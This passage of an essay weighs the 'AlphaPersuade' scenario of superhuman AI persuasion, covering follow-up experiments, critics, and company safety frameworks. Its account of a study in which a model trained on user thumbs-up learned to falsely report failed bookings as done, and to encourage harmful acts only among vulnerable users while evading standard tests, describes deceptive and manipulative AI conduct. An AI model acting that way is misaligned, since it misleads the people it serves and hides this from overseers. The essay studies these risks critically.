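Linch objects that we may learn little about ordinary donations from such small ones. The objection is fair, since giving away part of a survey bonus is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the decision low-stakes and suggest testing large or recurring donations. Still, the people being persuaded gave up real money, and the canvassers were asking for the same small sums for a cause they knew well.

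### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their persuadees again. In the three experiments on policy issues, 2,782 people rated the same positions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

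Earlier studies with shorter follow-ups found more of the effect remaining. About a third remained after a month in the experiments on voters, and slightly more in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. About 14% of AI's effect remained in the longer follow-up, which suggests that most of a single conversation's effect is gone within a year. Some changes may last longer. Linch cites an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

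Politeness can't easily explain an effect that researchers can still measure months later. But the effect weakens over time, so a persuader who wanted it to last would probably have to persuade people again.

### Voice, video and long relationships

The people being persuaded were paid volunteers in online studies who read a stranger's messages attentively for 15 minutes. People who would never choose such a conversation might respond differently.

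The text format matters even more, because it favours whoever can write fastest. An elite debater took 95 seconds to send an average message of 54 words, which would take about 20 seconds to say aloud. The AI's average message would take about two minutes to say, and a listener could interrupt. If AI's advantage comes from writing more, it should be smaller in speech. Tone of voice and a friendly face might also help humans, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

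AI can change minds by voice. In an experiment with 616 participants, reported in *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. They told the model to maintain either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, but did not tell it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards the model's position in both cases, and further when that position was pro-feminist. The model flattered and accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. The experiment had no human persuaders, and Frantzi and colleagues say there is little evidence comparing voice AI with humans or with text.

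Harris and Raskin's "race to intimacy" involves a chatbot that a person has known for months and confides in, which might make it far more persuasive than a stranger. Repeated conversations could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or give the person more chances to catch the chatbot being wrong, as in the quiz. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has begun to collect data on repeated contact by having 770 Italian adults talk with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. Four scheduled chats about climate change or maths anxiety are still very different from a friendship. A trial described in *Tailored to you* (2026) came closer by varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. It found some effects on attachment, which is different from persuasion, and neither project compared the AI with a human friend.

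## The charge that the scenario is speculative

No company has announced a system like AlphaPersuade, so the scenario is still speculative. The best-known critics of Harris and Raskin, however, attacked the talk as a whole. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's April 2023 article for Techdirt, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) never mention AlphaPersuade. Steven Levy of WIRED heard the talk in New York, while the surviving video is from the San Francisco gathering. Researchers who doubt that persuasion is powerful have mostly written about propaganda and elections. Their arguments are relevant to AlphaPersuade but were not written in response to it.

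### Possibilities told as facts

Weiss-Blatt, the author of a book about the backlash against technology companies, accused Harris and Raskin of reusing the scare tactics of *The Social Dilemma*. She objected that they blamed algorithms for social harms with certainty, when the research is inconclusive. She also thought their nickname for the new models, "Gollem-class AIs", made software sound like a monster. The Daily Beast likened Harris to the "science populists" described by the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan, gifted storytellers who build sensational stories around scientific facts.

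Both articles focus on Harris and Raskin's claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. According to Weiss-Blatt, 738 people took the survey, 162 of them answered that question, and 81 gave a figure of 10% or more. The Daily Beast says that only 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted answered the extinction question, but this exaggerates the survey's weakness, because the organisers put the question to only some participants. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is tolerable. The bigger problems are that only 17% of the people contacted took part, and that the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. When the journalist Kara Swisher raised the survey's weaknesses with Harris, he replied, "Don't trust one survey," but weeks later he co-wrote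 a *New York Times* essay that relied on it.

The charge is also fair when applied to AlphaPersuade, although the critics didn't make it. Raskin was careless with some of the facts the scenario depends on, though that survey isn't one of them. He gave the wrong number for AlphaGo's games. He also presented as settled the claim that GPT models had nearly the theory of mind of a nine-year-old. In February 2023, a month before the talk, the psychologist Tomer Ullman had shown that trivial changes to the test stories made GPT-3.5 fail them. And Raskin called AlphaPersuade "completely possible" without pointing to any experiment in which self-play had made a model more persuasive.

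Levy's criticism was milder. In a summary that Weiss-Blatt quotes in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, he granted that companies need to be thoughtful about rolling out AI, but said it is hard to think clearly about something "presented as the apocalypse".

Harris and Raskin wanted to act before the harm became entrenched. "We only get one shot," the Center for Humane Technology wrote when it released the talk. People who want to prevent a harm have to describe it before it happens, so the fact that AlphaPersuade didn't exist is a weak objection. But this doesn't excuse Raskin's certainty. The case for caution would have been almost as good if he had said that a laboratory might build such a system.

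### How hard people are to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a deeper reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that evolution must have made people hard to fool. If people believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and communication would collapse. In what Mercier calls "open vigilance", people compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. If a claim fails these checks, they usually keep the opinion they had.

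Field experiments on election campaigns support him. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 experiments on how campaign contact, such as advertising and canvassing, affects voters' choices in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect was zero. If vigilance works this well, more training might make AlphaPersuade a better talker without making people easier to persuade.

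But Mercier does expect good reasons to change minds, and the experiments on AI found much the same, since models persuaded best when they gave people a lot of information. Vigilance depends on being able to check that information. Someone with no idea what a housing policy costs has nothing to compare a false figure with, and nobody can look up dozens of claims during a short chat. That may be why people in those experiments were so poor at spotting errors. A persuader may not need to overcome people's vigilance if it can supply plausible claims faster than they can check them.

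Evolution might also have made humans about as persuasive as anything can be. Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber have argued that human reasoning evolved largely for persuading others and judging their arguments. People have been persuading each other for far longer than the few thousand years they have played Go, so an AI may have less room to surpass the best human persuaders than it had to surpass the best Go players.

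The problem with this argument is that evolution was working with humans, who speak about 150 words a minute and forget most of what they read. AI has neither limit, and its lead over elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came largely from the number of claims it could make. A mathematical result also suggests that humans have left room for improvement. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz treats persuasion as a search for the right information to present. He proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time, while a listener who receives the message can easily tell that it is convincing.

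Suppose a persuader has 20 relevant facts and must decide which to mention. There are 2²⁰ possible selections, or just over a million. With 40 facts there are about a trillion. No human persuader considers more than a handful. A computer can't try them all either once the list is long enough, so Wojtowicz's proof counts against any perfect persuader. But AlphaPersuade would only have to search better than people do.

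In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay on generative AI and elections, the media and misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that fears about AI's influence on voters go beyond the evidence. They think persuasive skill is the wrong thing to worry about, because mass persuasion is difficult and most political messages get little attention, however well written. Making messages cheaper or better does little if the audience isn't paying attention. Persuasion experiments avoid this problem by paying people for their attention, which probably explains much of the gap between the experiments' results and Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect.

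This argument works well for propaganda but less well for chatbots, because people choose to open a chatbot and ask it questions. In Raskin's story, the "race to intimacy" secures users' attention. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper from the same month as the talk, similarly argues that humanlike AI systems may form lasting relationships with their users and become more persuasive as a result.

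Small effects can matter once a persuader has an audience. If 5 million voters discussed an election with the same chatbot and 1 in 200 switched sides, 25,000 people would change their votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 50,000. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes in total. The example assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone in one direction, that no rival pushes back, and that the effect lasts until people vote. The last assumption is the easiest to meet, since whoever controlled the chatbot could wait until the final week to start persuading voters.

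Some people seem able to change minds far more than any experiment has. Charles Manson got his followers to kill for him, and the black musician Daryl Davis befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and led some of them to leave it. Both used much more than words. Manson had drugs and an isolated ranch, and Davis gave people years of friendship. Cults also fail with nearly everyone they approach. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's workshops near London in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Even a 4% success rate would be alarming in a product with millions of users, but Barker's subjects had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group.

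Mercier's argument makes it very unlikely that a chatbot could talk anyone into anything, but it gives much less reason to doubt that one could persuade better than people do.

### Whether anyone would build it

Raskin's scenario also depends on companies wanting such a system enough to risk a scandal, and it might seem that none of them has a good enough reason to take that risk.

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt borrows the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about Facebook's influence helped its sales, because advertisers would love "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything". Bernstein meant that people exaggerate such powers. But if advertisers will pay for a machine that only seems persuasive, they will presumably pay more for one that is, which gives companies a reason to build it.

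A company might also end up with a manipulative model without deciding to build one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and replies that earned a thumbs-down less likely.

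In one setting the model had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist to approve of something harmful, such as drug use, and rewarded it when it did, so the model learned to encourage them. Both habits appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training.

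Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. Adding safety examples did little to stop this behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task it also led the model to replace lies about tickets with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

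These users were simulated, and the researchers had written the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. The experiment showed that a model can find such people if they exist, but it didn't measure how common they are. A milder case involved real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

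El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to Raskin's game by having a model compete with itself for an audience. The model wrote rival versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner and, in one variant, also to predict the audience's comments. Unlike the players in AlphaPersuade, the competitors did not try to persuade each other, and there was only one pass of training.

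With the variant that used comments, the audience preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B to the original 55.9% of the time in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. El and Zou also had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

| Task | Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
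|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media | Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. The paper's summary makes the increases sound larger than they were. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and omits that Llama's disinformation fell. Several other changes are tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation, for example, increased by about four pitches in a test set of 1,024.

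El and Zou's test on people matters more for AlphaPersuade. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and chose which made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. Persuasive skill learned on simulated listeners can therefore carry over to people, at least for a single sales pitch. This weakens the objection that copies are not people, though choosing between two product descriptions is very different from changing a political opinion.

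So companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train models in ways that reward manipulation. But the models in these experiments mostly used crude flattery and exaggeration, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after people complained. A company would have less reason to withdraw a model if its users didn't notice they were being manipulated.

### What developers do about persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe risks before release, originally listed persuasion as a category to track. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying,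 and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI did not say there which criterion persuasion failed. The most likely one is the last, because researchers can evidently measure persuasion, and opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, its label for risks it was still learning to assess. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

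The subject returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI has defined capability levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand.

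OpenAI was also rewriting the older framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, the company's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, which leaves out persuasion.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as a risk and introduces lower warning levels for some dangers, but not for manipulation.

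Google DeepMind tests whether its models can manipulate people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, in which researchers told models to manipulate people's decisions about things like investments and dietary supplements. The models were least successful on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. The company has used the same methods to test Gemini 3 Pro.

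King distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and a test mainly for emotional pressure could miss an AI that persuades with false facts.

Google's framework also treats manipulation as misuse, meaning harm that other people do with its models, but in Raskin's scenario the company itself wants its AI to be persuasive so that it can keep its users. Google also reasons that releasing a dangerous model probably adds little risk if rivals already offer an equally capable one with few safeguards. That may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest, which is how Harris and Raskin expected the race to go.
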